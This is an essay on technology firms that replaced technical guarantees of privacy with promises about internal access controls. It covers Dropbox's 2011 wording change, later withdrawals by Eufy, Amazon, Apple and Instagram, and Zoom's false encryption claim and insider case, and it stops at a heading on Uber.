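# When technology firms replace technical guarantees with promises about internal access controls

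## The difference between "cannot" and "may not": Dropbox in 2011

Companies that store other people's data usually tell their customers who can read it. Some of these assurances are technical guarantees, which are claims that a system's design prevents an act, whatever the firm or its staff may want. Others are access-control promises, which are claims that the act is possible but that rules, permissions and logs restrict who may do it. *Engineering Privacy* (Spiekermann and Cranor, 2009) makes a similar distinction for software designers between "privacy-by-policy", which relies on notice and choice, and "privacy-by-architecture", which collects little identifiable data and keeps storage and processing on the user's own device.

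Technology firms have more than once offered a technical guarantee and later replaced it with a promise about internal access controls. AI developers now give both kinds of assurance about customers' conversations with their models, the security of model weights (the numbers learned in training, which let anyone who copies them run the model), and how the models will behave. The older and simpler case of Dropbox in 2011 shows what this change of wording involves.

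Dropbox, an American company, stores copies of its customers' files on its servers and synchronises them across the customers' devices. In the spring of 2011, when it had about 25 million users, it changed what it told them about who could open their files. The table gives the main changes, taken from *Complaint to FTC Alleges Cloud Service Dropbox Fails to Sync Security*, the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's account of the dispute that followed.

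| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | "Dropbox employees aren't able to access user files" | "Dropbox employees are prohibited from viewing the content of files you store" |
| Encryption | Stored files are encrypted and "inaccessible without your account password" | Stored files are encrypted |
| Other people | "Nobody can see your private files" without an invitation | "Other Dropbox users can't see your private files" without an invitation |

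The linguist Kai von Fintel used the change as an example in *Modal semantics in the news*. He wrote that any normal speaker would hear two distinct claims: "able to" concerns what is practically possible, while "prohibited" concerns things that are possible but against the rules. The change in the last row of the table, from "nobody" to "other Dropbox users", is easier to miss, but it means the statement no longer covers Dropbox's staff.

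The exact date of the change is a little uncertain. Gruber (2011), quoting *Wired*, put it at April 13. But CBS News' *At Dropbox, Even We Can't See Your Dat-- Er, Nevermind*, published some days later, found both wordings on the site at once, "aren't able to" in the help pages and "prohibited" in the security overview.

### How deduplication gave it away

The evidence against the old wording came from the way Dropbox saved disk space. If two customers stored the same file, Dropbox kept one copy and linked both accounts to it, a practice called deduplication. Christopher Soghoian, a security researcher at Indiana University, explained the implications in a blog post of April 12, 2011. Another researcher, Ashkan Soltani, had confirmed the practice in a few minutes with a packet sniffer, a program that records network traffic. When he uploaded a new, randomly generated file of 6.8 megabytes,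 it produced 7.4 megabytes of traffic. A 6.4-megabyte file that a different account had already stored produced only 16 kilobytes, because Dropbox recognised the file and skipped the upload.

Soghoian inferred that Dropbox must have the keys. If each customer had encrypted files with a key that nobody else knew, the same video uploaded by two customers would have become two unrelated strings of bytes, and Dropbox could not have seen that they matched. It also could not have served one stored copy to both customers, since neither could decrypt what the other had encrypted. SpiderOak and Tarsnap, two rivals whose customers held their own keys, had to store twenty copies when twenty customers uploaded the same file.

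This inference is good but not conclusive, as developers of Tahoe-LAFS, another storage system, pointed out in the comments under the post. In a method called convergent encryption, the user's computer calculates a hash H(F), a short fingerprint of the file F, and uses it as the key: K = H(F). Two people with the same file get the same key and the same encrypted bytes, so the provider can match the copies without knowing K. The drawback is that outsiders can test guesses about a file's contents. Take a bank letter that contains standard text plus a name, an account number and a balance. An attacker who knows all but 50 bits of it can try the 2⁵⁰ possible versions until one matches the fingerprint. Tahoe-LAFS therefore mixed a random secret s into the hash, K = H(s, F), and gave each user a different s. This blocks the guessing but also prevents deduplication between users.

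A service that recognises identical files from different customers can generally read them, or at least check a guess about their contents. Password resets were more direct evidence that Dropbox could read its customers' files. Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn, one of the Tahoe-LAFS developers, observed that customers who forgot their passwords could reset them and get their files back. The encryption key therefore could not depend on anything that only the customer knew.

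A week later, the programmer Miguel de Icaza reached the same conclusion without taking any measurements. Dropbox had just rewritten its terms of service to explain that it would remove its encryption from files before giving them to the police. As de Icaza argued in *Dropbox Lack of Security* (2011), a company cannot decrypt files for the government if its employees are unable to access them.

### Who holds the key

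Customers learn little from the word "encrypted" unless they also know who holds the key. Encryption in transit protects data as it travels between the customer's device and the provider's server. The two machines share a temporary key, so an eavesdropper on the network cannot read the file, but the server can. Encryption at rest protects files stored on the provider's disks, so someone who steals a disk cannot read them. The provider normally keeps that key. With end-to-end encryption, only the communicating users hold the keys, so the provider cannot read the content at any stage.

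In 2011, Dropbox encrypted data in transit and at rest, except for some metadata that its mobile apps sent in the clear. It managed the keys to stored files itself, for ordinary commercial reasons. Customers wanted to open files through a website, see previews and share folders, and a server must be able to read a file to generate a preview of it. In *Dropbox Security*, Schneier (2011) thought this trade-off was fine for most people, because a provider that does more than store and return files needs to see the plaintext. He thought those who mind should encrypt their files before uploading them.

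Dropbox now sells end-to-end encryption for team folders, but only on business plans. The customer's device encrypts the files, and only the team holds the key. According to Dropbox's *Encrypted team folders*, customers who turn it on lose content search, previews, shared links, the company's AI features and access through the mobile app. File names and dates stay readable, and a file copied out of the folder loses its protection.

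Customer-managed keys are a compromise in which the provider stores or processes the data, but the customer controls the keys and can revoke them. *Making file encryption fast and secure for teams with advanced key management* (Ranjan and Rodriguez, 2025) describes Dropbox's version. Each team has a top-level key inside a tamper-resistant hardware module. That key unlocks a key for each folder tree, which unlocks a separate key for every four-megabyte block of data. Dropbox's servers use this chain of keys whenever someone opens a file, so search and previews keep working and Dropbox can still read the files. The customer can disable the top-level key, which cuts off everyone's access, including Dropbox's.

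### The complaint, and Dropbox's reply

On May 11, 2011, Soghoian filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, where he had once worked as a technologist. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary, he alleged that Dropbox had deceived its customers, in breach of Section 5 of the FTC Act, and had left their files open to government demands, hackers and rogue insiders. He also argued that Dropbox had a competitive advantage because it advertised the same protection as rivals with customer-held keys, while deduplication saved it storage and bandwidth that those rivals had to pay for.

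A spokesperson told Dark Reading, a security news site, that the complaint was "without merit". The founders, Drew Houston and Arash Ferdowsi, gave a fuller defence in a blog post of April 21, to which Dropbox (2011) added a section on May 16. They wrote that the sentence about employees meant that access controls on Dropbox's servers and strict policies prevented employee access, and that it "didn't say anything about who holds encryption keys". Ferdowsi had already told CBS News that the sentence was not intentionally misleading, though he could see why people had misread it. Computerworld's *Dropbox speaks out on data security controversy* (2011) also pointed out that the facts were already public, in forum threads up to three years old where support staff explained how the encryption worked.

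This defence is only partly right. Most employees may well have had no way to open a customer's file, and a determined reader of the forums could have learned who had the keys. But the April post also conceded that a small number of employees "must be able to access user data" when the law requires it. The statement that employees "aren't able to" do so was therefore false, even on Dropbox's own reading.

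Dropbox's controls were also partly technical, because software enforced them, but they were not a technical guarantee. The company set the permissions and could change them, so an employee's access to a file ultimately depended on Dropbox's decision.

No FTC charge, order or closing letter about the complaint is publicly known. The FTC had acted on such complaints before. *Consumer Cases*, a list kept by the privacy group EPIC, includes a complaint about Microsoft's Passport login service, after which the FTC required Microsoft to set up a full security programme. Since the FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, outsiders can't tell whether it investigated Dropbox and found nothing or never investigated.

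### Correction, withdrawal, exception

Dropbox called its new wording a clarification, as firms in its position usually do. The term can cover three kinds of change, and the differences matter to customers. A correction replaces a claim that was never true, a withdrawal removes a claim that was true, and an exception keeps the claim but adds new carve-outs. Customers may dislike a withdrawal or an exception, but only a correction means that the claim they had relied on was false at the time.

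In April 2011 Dropbox corrected the description of its storage system. The system itself had not changed, and Dropbox had held the keys all along. In July, Dropbox's *Changes to our policies (updated)* (2011) announced that the security overview now said the company managed the keys and that the privacy policy now mentioned deduplication.

Dropbox's April 2011 post gave one reason for staff to open customers' files, a legal requirement. By September 2024, its help page on who can see those files listed two more: enforcing its terms of service, and making sure that its systems work as designed, which covers debugging, checking search results and "developing image search functionality". Some of this may be fuller description rather than wider practice, because a 2011 help page had offered legal demands only as an example. Still, the 2024 page permits access for product development, which the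 April 2011 post did not mention. The same distinction between "cannot" and "may not" applies to Zoom's claim that its video meetings had end-to-end encryption, and to the rule on retaining business customers' data that Anthropic introduced in 2026.

### Four threats

How much the choice between a technical guarantee and an access-control promise matters depends on whom the customer is worried about.

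Firms talk most about the threat of an outside thief. A well-run access-control system protects against one, but that protection fails completely if the system that checks identities fails. On June 19, 2011, two months after the change of wording, Dropbox released a code update that broke its login check. According to eWeek's *Dropbox Accidentally Turned Off Passwords on File Storage Service*, anyone could enter any account for nearly four hours by typing any string as the password. The damage seems to have been small. Dropbox's *Yesterday's Authentication Bug* (2011) reported fewer than a hundred affected users and no modified files. But eWeek traced the exposure to Dropbox's control of the keys, which let it decrypt files on its own servers. If customers had held the keys, an intruder who got past the broken login check would have found encrypted data.

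Dropbox's old wording promised the most against insiders, meaning employees or contractors who already have some legitimate access to the system, and its new wording promises much less. Permissions can reduce the number of people able to look at users' files, and logs can deter them. CBS News was unpersuaded. It cited two cases at Google in which engineers had accessed private data without permission, and said that if policies and system controls were enough, no company would suffer theft by its own employees. End-to-end encryption prevents the provider's staff from reading the files, but not the customer's own colleagues, who share the team's key.

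Internal rules don't protect users' data from a legal demand, because the rules permit the company to comply. Ferdowsi argued in a comment under Soghoian's post that deduplication made no difference, since police need a warrant or a court order however a company sets up its servers. He was right about the procedure, but a provider without the key can hand over only encrypted content and whatever metadata it keeps. In April 2011 Dropbox was receiving about one government request a month. In the first half of 2024, according to Dropbox's *Request Types*, it received 1,336 search warrants and handed over content in response to 1,042 of them. AI developers also receive such demands, though so far in smaller numbers. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* lists 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025, of which 62 led to disclosure.

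An access-control promise is weakest when the firm changes its mind, whether under new management, under financial pressure or because it has found a new use for the data. The firm can quickly rewrite its policy, and the new policy can apply to files that customers uploaded years earlier under the old one. End-to-end encryption makes this change harder but not impossible, because the provider also writes the encryption software. To read the files, it would have to send altered software to customers' machines or secretly add a false device to the team. Freudenreich and Pfundmeier (2024), in *Implementing end-to-end encryption for Dropbox teams*, describe a defence against false devices in which administrators compare security codes over a separate channel. They made it optional because people find it cumbersome.

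### Who would find out

If an assurance of this sort were broken tomorrow, who outside the firm would find out, and how?

If Dropbox broke its promise about access controls, its customers would mostly not find out unless the company told them. An employee who opens a file leaves no trace that its owner can see. After the login failure of June 2011, Dropbox had to use its own records to work out whose accounts strangers had probably entered, and those customers learned of it from the company's email. Dropbox may not be free to tell customers about legal demands. Courts frequently attach non-disclosure orders to these demands, according to Dropbox's transparency pages, and 11.5% of the warrants in the first half of 2024 came with gag orders of indefinite length.

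Outsiders caught the false description because they could see evidence against it: a file that uploaded too fast, a password reset that should not have worked, and a clause in the terms of service that contradicted the help page. They still have to watch for such claims. In *How secure are my files on Dropbox*, a more recent thread started by alee007 on Dropbox's forum, a company moderator assured the customer that employees "can't access your files or see their contents". Another user replied that this was technically incorrect and linked to the help page.

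## Changed wording: withdrawn claims in consumer products

Critics caught Dropbox partly by comparing its old help page with the new one. Other firms can be checked the same way because public web archives keep dated copies of pages that companies later edit. Between 2022 and 2026, four makers of consumer products withdrew a claim that they could not access certain data. Eufy's claim about its cameras had never been true, while Amazon, Apple and Instagram withdrew protections that, as far as anyone has shown, had worked.

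### Eufy's cameras

Anker, a Chinese electronics company, advertised its Eufy home security cameras as private, with end-to-end encryption and footage stored only in the customer's home. In November 2022 the security consultant Paul Moore found that the cameras sent data to the cloud even when the owner had switched off cloud storage. According to MacRumors' *Anker Admits Eufy Cameras Did Not Offer End-to-End Encryption as Promised* (2023), viewers could also allegedly watch live streams in VLC, an ordinary media player. AppleInsider's *Anker admits that Eufy cameras were never encrypted* added that a viewer needed only the stream's web address.

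When a camera detected movement, it made a small preview picture and uploaded it through a rented Amazon server for the alert on the owner's phone. The server encrypted the picture on arrival, as gHacks' *Anker Confirms Eufy Cameras Not Fully Encrypted, Raising Concerns* explains, but this was only encryption at rest. The live streams were a worse problem because they could leave the camera without end-to-end encryption.

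According to AppleInsider, Anker first responded by warning users about the uploads rather than stopping them. In December 2022, The Verge reported that the company had deleted ten promises from its privacy page. Customers could not tell from the deletions whether the promises had ever been true. On January 31, 2023, Hollister (2023) reported in *Anker finally comes clean about its Eufy security cameras* that Anker had admitted the cameras were not natively end-to-end encrypted. 9to5Mac's *Anker admits to lying about Eufy security camera encryption* notes that Anker explained itself only after The Verge threatened to publish a story about the company's silence.

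Anker had a reasonable case on the previews, since a picture must be sent somehow to appear in an alert, but it could have told customers this from the beginning. 9to5Mac describes the unencrypted video as an exception to the general claim, but that exception already existed when Anker made the claim, so the change in wording was a correction.

Dropbox had rewritten its description to fit its system, whereas Anker changed both. In a statement to The Verge that Digital Trends reproduced, Anker's head of communications, Eric Villines, said that all video passing between a customer's device and Eufy's app or web portal now had end-to-end encryption. Customers therefore got much of what Anker had advertised, but some time after they had paid for it. In 2025 New York's attorney general announced a $450,000 settlement with three companies that distributed the cameras.

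### Amazon's Echo speakers

An Echo is a speaker that answers spoken requests through Amazon's assistant, Alexa. It normally sends a recording of each request to Amazon's servers, which interpret it. In 2021 Amazon introduced on-device processing, along with a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". The name was fairly exact, since Amazon promised to keep the audio on the speaker but did not rule out learning about the request in other ways.

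Few people could use the setting. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* lists only three compatible models, the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, and says the setting was limited to customers in the United States whose devices were set to English. In March 2025, Amazon emailed customers who had the setting on to say it would stop working on March 28. SlashGear's *Amazon's New Policy Change Might Make You Throw Out Your Alexa Device* says Amazon made no public announcement.

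In the email, Amazon gave its expansion of Alexa with generative AI features as the reason. A spokesperson added that these features rely on the processing power of Amazon's cloud, and that the company was concentrating on the privacy tools its customers use most. The first point is serious, because the models behind a conversational assistant need far more computing power than a small speaker has, so the new Alexa could not have run on the device. But that doesn't explain why customers who were content with the old Alexa had to lose the setting too. Amazon presumably did not want to pay to maintain a second version for three device models.

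*Amazon just killed a vital Alexa privacy feature* (Gülen, 2025) reported that Amazon moved customers who did nothing to the "Don't save recordings" setting. The speaker now sends the audio to Amazon, which promises to delete it after processing. *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (The Conversation, 2025) notes that this setting disables personalisation, and *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) notes that it affects Voice ID, the feature Alexa uses to recognise who is speaking.

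The withdrawal also changed who could check the claim. Under the old setting, a researcher could in principle have watched the speaker's network traffic for uploads large enough to contain audio, much as Soltani did with Dropbox. Deletion happens on Amazon's servers, where customers can't observe it. Amazon's record on deletion is also imperfect. In 2023 it agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty in a case about children's voice recordings that it had kept, as Werd I/O's *Everything you say to your Echo will be sent to Amazon* recalls.

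### Apple's encrypted backups in the United Kingdom

By default, Apple encrypts the backups, photos and files that customers store in iCloud and holds the keys in its data centres. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection keep the keys to most of this data on their own devices. According to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the feature gives backups, iCloud Drive, photos and notes end-to-end encryption, but Apple still holds the keys to mail, contacts and calendars. Apple also can't help customers who lose access to their accounts, so they must set up a recovery contact or recovery key before turning the feature on.

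In February 2025, Apple stopped offering its encrypted iCloud security feature to new users in the UK. MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Encrypted iCloud Security Feature in UK Amid Government Backdoor Demands* (2025) tied the decision to a secret order called a technical capability notice. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British government can use such a notice to require a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations.

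Apple told customers that it could "no longer offer" the feature and was "deeply disappointed", but gave no cause. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that if the cause was a notice, the law prohibited Apple from confirming it. Apple repeated that it had never built a backdoor or master key and never would. Removing the feature was consistent with that promise, but it left new British customers without the guarantee, because they stayed on the standard service, for which Apple already had the keys.

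Withdrawing ADP from existing users was harder. *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a notice in which Apple wrote that it "cannot disable ADP automatically for these users". Apple does not have their keys, so the customer's own device has to provide them. This is some evidence that the guarantee was real, although Apple, like Dropbox, writes the encryption software. Apple can still put pressure on these customers, because it has told them that they must eventually turn the feature off to keep using iCloud. By November 19, 2026, it had set no deadline. Tsai wonders whether it will ever lock anyone out.

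The legal position took almost two years to become public. Apple brought a first claim against the government in early 2025, according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal judges who heard the dispute (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). That August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The *Financial Times* then reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, which is believed to cover only the UK, according to the anoni.net account. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

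On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. It has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and a full hearing is expected in the first half of 2027. The contents remain secret, so outsiders cannot be sure that withdrawing the feature satisfied the order. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, thinks that Apple effectively complied. That is plausible for a notice limited to Britain, but less so for the original order, which covered iCloud customers worldwide, according to a court filing described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

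The government argues that a judge can authorise a search of a suspect's home, parcel or car, and that online storage should be no different. It adds that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice only requires the company to remain able to do so. Apple's customers can reply that a search warrant affects one suspect, while removing the feature denied it to everyone in the country who had not yet turned it on, including people who wanted protection from thieves.

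Apple withdrew the claim for British customers, but in its worldwide description of iCloud the change looks more like an exception, because the claim still stands everywhere else. British users keep end-to-end encryption for 15 categories of data that had it by default.

### Instagram's encrypted messages

Meta, which owns Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, spent years promising more encryption. In 2019 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named end-to-end encryption as a principle of the company's future. Su (2022) wrote in *Testing End-to-End Encrypted Backups and More on Messenger* that Meta was working to make it the default on Messenger and Instagram and planned a global rollout in 2023. Meta made it the default on Messenger that December but never did so on Instagram. According to Engadget's *Meta is killing end-to-end encryption in Instagram DMs*, Instagram users in "some areas" could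 switch encryption on, one chat at a time.

On March 9, 2026, Meta added a note to the top of Su's old post saying that very few people were choosing encrypted messages, so it would remove the option, and that anyone who wanted them could use WhatsApp. The feature ended worldwide on May 8, and Meta offered people with affected chats a way to download their messages. For a while, Instagram's help page gave the end date directly above the old assurance that nobody, "not even Meta", could see or hear encrypted messages and calls. *End-to-end encrypted messaging on Instagram will no longer be supported*, a forum's copy of the page, shows both statements.

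Meta withdrew a working feature when it removed encrypted chats, whereas encryption by default was a plan it had promised and then dropped. EFF, a digital rights group, gave the company some credit for admitting this openly, because in its view most firms leave such promises undelivered until people forget them.

Low use is a better reason than Meta's critics acknowledge. Encrypted chats take more work to maintain because ordinary features stop working in them, as in Dropbox's encrypted folders. Su's post, for example, describes Messenger's engineers separately rebuilding backups, unsending, replies to Stories and the syncing of deleted messages for encrypted chats. A company might reasonably decline to repeat that work for a handful of users who have WhatsApp on the same phone.

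But Meta contributed to the low numbers. Turning encryption on took four steps, according to EFF, and few people knew the option existed. *Built to fail* (Sifaoui, 2026) argues that low adoption is the expected result when a feature is optional and available only in some regions, so it is weak evidence of what users want.

Sifaoui also lists pressures that Meta's note did not mention. Internal documents from a lawsuit by New Mexico included an estimate that default encryption could cut the number of child abuse reports Meta sends to the US clearing house by around 65%. The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, and that duty took effect eleven days after the encryption ended. Meta had also disclosed in December 2025 that conversations with its AI tools might inform advertising.

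The child safety concern is the most serious of these. *Instagram privacy tech is turned off today* (BBC) reports that children's charities welcomed the removal of encryption. In *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* (Gioino, 2026), Brian Long, whose company sells defences against AI-powered fraud, similarly argues that a safety team that can read messages can warn people before they lose money to scams. None of this establishes Meta's motive, though. The company kept encryption on WhatsApp and Messenger, which face the same abuse and legal problems. Participants in an encrypted chat could also already report messages to Meta, so a request to take down content did not always depend on scanning.

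Users who stay on Instagram now rely on Meta's policies to keep its staff from reading their messages. The loss of encryption still affects how people receive the company's products. When Meta launched a separate messaging app, Direct, in November 2026, GadgetBond's *Meta's new Direct app raises fresh privacy questions* (2026) cited that loss as one reason for concern.

### Why the firms gave up their claims

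The cases involve five causes, which the firms did not all state.

| Cause | Case | Did the firm give this reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim false from the start | Eufy, and Dropbox before it | Anker did, under pressure from a journalist |
| New features | Amazon Echo | Yes |
| Legal compulsion | Apple | No, and the law would have prohibited it |
| Cost of serving few users | Instagram, probably Amazon Echo | Both firms pointed to use, neither to cost |
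| Safety monitoring | Possibly Instagram | Not in Meta's note |

Safety monitoring can also be a reason for a firm never to offer a technical guarantee. TikTok told Gioino that it deliberately does not use end-to-end encryption for messages, partly to deter people who would share illegal material. Instead, it promises that access is "strictly limited, subject to internal authorization controls", and open only to trained staff with a demonstrated need. Customers may dislike this arrangement, but TikTok did not withdraw an earlier guarantee to adopt it.

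Sifaoui suggests that a privacy feature is real if it is on by default and fragile if users must go looking for it. This fits the withdrawals by Amazon, Apple and Meta, since customers had to switch on what each company withdrew, and Meta has kept the encryption that is standard on WhatsApp. But it doesn't fit Eufy's claim, which covered every customer without any setting and was false. Low demand was also not why Apple withdrew its feature. If the feature had been a popular default, the British government's order might have been politically riskier, but the government would also have had more reason to issue one.

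### What a changed page can show

An edited page is good evidence that a firm has stopped making a claim, but poor evidence of what happened inside the firm before or after the edit. When Anker deleted its promises in December 2022, the cameras did not change that day, and customers could not tell from the deletion alone whether Anker was correcting a false claim or about to remove a working protection. Moore's tests and the later admission settled that question. Comparing versions of the page could not have shown whether an employee had looked at anyone's footage. Similarly, the wording of Amazon's promise to delete recordings could stay the same for years while its practice changed.

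The dates of archived pages are also an inexact guide to when wording changed, because a capture proves only that the words were there that day. The Consumer Rights Wiki, which records changes like Amazon's, found an Echo product page that still listed the local-processing feature shortly before the feature was removed. An archived copy of that page dates from September 2022, but Amazon had introduced the feature in 2021. Amazon announced the end of the feature by email, so someone who watched only its product pages would have missed the news.

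A company's stated reasons need separate evidence, as Apple's case shows. In 2025, readers of its support page could learn that the feature was being withdrawn, but Apple was not free to publish the most important fact about the decision. Journalists reported that fact, citing unnamed officials, and the tribunal confirmed it 21 months later.

These four cases can't show how often firms abandon such claims, either, because nobody has counted the similar claims that firms made and kept over the same years. We know about the four because a researcher tested a camera, a reporter kept asking, or customers noticed that a setting was about to disappear. This selection probably favours withdrawals over corrections, because users tend to notice when a company takes a feature away, whereas a false claim can stay on a website indefinitely if nobody tests the product.

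## What investigators found behind promises about staff access

Regulators and prosecutors can make a company hand over its logs, policies and internal messages, so their files on Zoom, Uber, Ring and Twitter show in unusual detail how promises about staff access worked in practice.

Much of this account consists of allegations. The FTC can issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and all four companies settled before a court could test the evidence. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Zoom neither admitted nor denied the agency's allegations.

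The cases also overrepresent failures, because investigators rarely examine controls that worked. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote in a dissent published with the FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020) that many of the agency's data cases had followed press coverage of technical experts' discoveries. The cases can therefore show how controls fail, but not how often they do.

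### Zoom's encryption claim

From at least June 2016, the American video-meeting company Zoom told customers that its meetings had end-to-end encryption, often adding that the keys were 256 bits long. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Zoom Video Communications, Inc.*, it made the claim on its website, in its security guides, in its advice to healthcare customers and in replies to people who asked. Users who hovered over a green padlock in the app saw "Zoom is using an end to end encrypted connection".

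In fact Zoom's servers, some of them in China, held the keys to every meeting except those that customers hosted on their own servers. Zoom could therefore decrypt the other meetings, which included therapy sessions, medical appointments and Alcoholics Anonymous meetings. Between December 2019 and April 2020, as the pandemic kept people at home, the number of daily participants rose from about 10 million to 300 million.

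The FTC treated Zoom's claim about key length as a separate deception, because Zoom actually used 128-bit keys. This was the lesser problem, since a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many for anyone to try, and a longer key would not have kept Zoom out if Zoom held it. The company also used Electronic Code Book mode, which turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks and can leave patterns visible. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined the system from outside in the spring of 2020. According to Mitchell Williams' *So What's All This About Zoom?*, it found that each meeting used a single key, which apparently came from Zoom's servers, and that this key was enough to decrypt intercepted traffic.

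Two days before Citizen Lab published its findings, Zoom's chief product officer apologised in *The Facts Around Zoom and Encryption for Meetings/Webinars* (Gal, 2020) for "incorrectly suggesting" that the company's meetings could use end-to-end encryption. He blamed a "discrepancy" between the commonly accepted definition of the term and Zoom's use of it. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a Zoom white paper of January 2019, which used the ordinary definition and told customers that only participants with the key could decrypt a meeting.

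Gal also claimed that Zoom encrypted a meeting's content on the sender's device and did not decrypt it on the way to the other participants, as long as everyone joined through Zoom's own software and nobody recorded the meeting. When someone dialled in by telephone, or the host recorded to Zoom's cloud, a program called a connector joined the meeting from Zoom's servers and decrypted the content there.

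He then explained that Zoom ran the system that managed the keys, and that it had "robust and validated internal controls to prevent unauthorized access". He added that Zoom had never built a way to decrypt live meetings for the police, and had no way to add an employee to a meeting without showing that person in the participant list. These assurances are useful, but weaker than Zoom's earlier claim that it could not decrypt customers' meetings. Like Dropbox, Zoom had corrected its claim, and now said that it did not decrypt meetings and that its controls prevented abuse.

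The FTC's complaint gives reasons to doubt that the controls were robust. The agency alleged that Zoom did not monitor contractors with access to its network, did not require a second proof of identity for remote access, and was a year or more behind in installing security updates on some systems. It also alleged that Zoom left recordings unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days, despite telling customers that it moved them to secure storage once a meeting ended. The FTC did not allege that an employee had listened to a meeting, and its allegations do not establish that one had. On April 3, 2020, Zoom's chief executive acknowledged in *Response to Research From University of Toronto's Citizen Lab* (Yuan, 2020) that some meetings might have connected to systems in China by mistake while the company was hurriedly adding servers.

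### A settlement without notice

The FTC announced its settlement with Zoom in November 2020, after a three-to-two vote. The order prohibits Zoom from misrepresenting its security and requires it to run a security programme, with an outside assessment every two years for twenty years. A senior manager must certify each year that the company is complying. According to Hunton, the commissioners finalised the order in January 2021, again by three to two.

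Zoom did not have to pay anything or tell its customers that its claim had been false. Chopra objected to both. He argued that customers deserved to know the product lacked a feature they had relied on, and that some might need to take steps to protect themselves. Press reports would not necessarily reach them all, because other companies sold Zoom's technology under their own brands. He also wanted the FTC to release small businesses from contracts they had signed because of false claims. Small businesses were Zoom's typical paying customers. It had about 600,000 paying customers in July 2019, and 88% of them had ten or fewer employees.

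The majority replied that broader remedies would probably require long litigation, that a court was unlikely to grant them, and that millions of people needed better protection immediately. This argument is fair for refunds but weaker for notice, which costs little. The proposed order in the FTC's 2023 settlement with Ring did require the company to tell consumers about the case, as Security Magazine reported.

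### How an employee got around Zoom's controls

On December 18, 2020, US prosecutors announced charges against Xinjiang Jin, also known as Julien Jin, who had been Zoom's liaison with the Chinese police and intelligence services. The Justice Department's *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings* accused him of conspiring to harass people and to unlawfully transfer their identifying details. Prosecutors later added nine defendants. According to the Justice Department's *Eight Chinese Government Officials Charged*, all ten were believed to be in China and remained at large. What follows is mostly the prosecutors' account, which has not been tested at trial.

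Zoom's terms of service said the company would not access customers' content except in limited circumstances, such as when the law required it. From October 2018, it also had a written policy that required government officials to submit requests in writing and a dedicated team to handle them. The Justice Department's *United States of America against Jin Xinjiang* describes a separate route for China, in which officials telephoned Jin or met him, and he and his colleagues handled their demands without consulting Zoom's lawyers.

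In the spring of 2020, Zoom's chief legal officer revoked China-based employees' access to customer data stored in the United States. As a result, Jin could no longer use the system where he had looked up American users. He complained to a senior colleague in the United States that without it he could not "do a lot of things" that the Chinese police expected, including shutting down an offending meeting within one minute.

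The same colleague had already suggested a way around the restriction. Another US employee could let Jin use a "remote" computer connected to the American servers. In May, Jin asked that employee to restore his access through the machine, and the employee agreed.

Jin could also ask his American colleagues for data. On June 1, 2020, one of them sent him records of an online meeting held the day before to commemorate the Tiananmen Square massacre of June 4, 1989. The records appeared to list every participant's name, internet address and device. The employee also sent a spreadsheet with about 23,000 account and user IDs, after Chinese police asked about Zoom's users in Xinjiang, a region where China has detained large numbers of Muslims. Investigators did not establish whether Jin passed on the spreadsheet.

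Jin needed American staff to agree before he could close meetings in the United States. Prosecutors allege that his associates fabricated grounds for doing so. They joined a commemoration on June 4 under false names, used pictures of Islamic State flags as their profile photographs, and then reported the meeting for promoting terrorism. Jin received 14 such complaints within about 20 minutes, at a work address that Zoom did not publish but had given to the Chinese authorities. He forwarded one of the pictures to his senior colleague in the United States, who agreed to end the meeting and close the host's account.

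Prosecutors presented the case as an insider threat, but their own evidence suggests that responsibility extended beyond one disloyal employee. The senior colleague had been helping to enforce Chinese censorship since 2017, and Jin had copied Zoom's chief executive into an email about blocked accounts. The chief legal officer, who had introduced the new controls, approved the closure of an earlier session of the June 4 meeting. Staff had not checked where its host lived, and the officer feared that China would block Zoom again, as it had for about ten weeks in 2019. Human Rights Watch's *How Zoom Violated its Own Terms of Service* (2020) blamed the company, arguing that it had "caved" to the Chinese government. Access controls offer little protection when an employee's managers also have reasons to grant the request.

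Zoom conceded part of this account in *Our Perspective on the DOJ Complaint* (2020). It said it had dismissed the employee for violations that included "attempting to circumvent certain internal access controls". It acknowledged that he had shared users' data with the Chinese authorities, or directed others to do so, and estimated that fewer than ten of those users were outside China. It described the Xinjiang data as anonymised and said it had no reason to believe he had passed it on. These admissions are better evidence than the allegations, since Zoom had little reason to make them if they were untrue. The estimate is less certain because Zoom was still investigating.

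Zoom also announced that it had "significantly enhanced" the controls that Gal had called robust eight months earlier. Its US legal department now had to approve how it handled every government request, and employees in China had limited access to its global network.

By then Zoom had given free and paying users worldwide the option of end-to-end encryption, which it had been advertising since 2016. But the feature would have done little to protect the people commemorating Tiananmen. According to prosecutors, Jin obtained their names, internet addresses and meeting records. Zoom could collect all of this without decrypting their meetings, and encryption doesn't stop a provider from closing a meeting.

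### Uber

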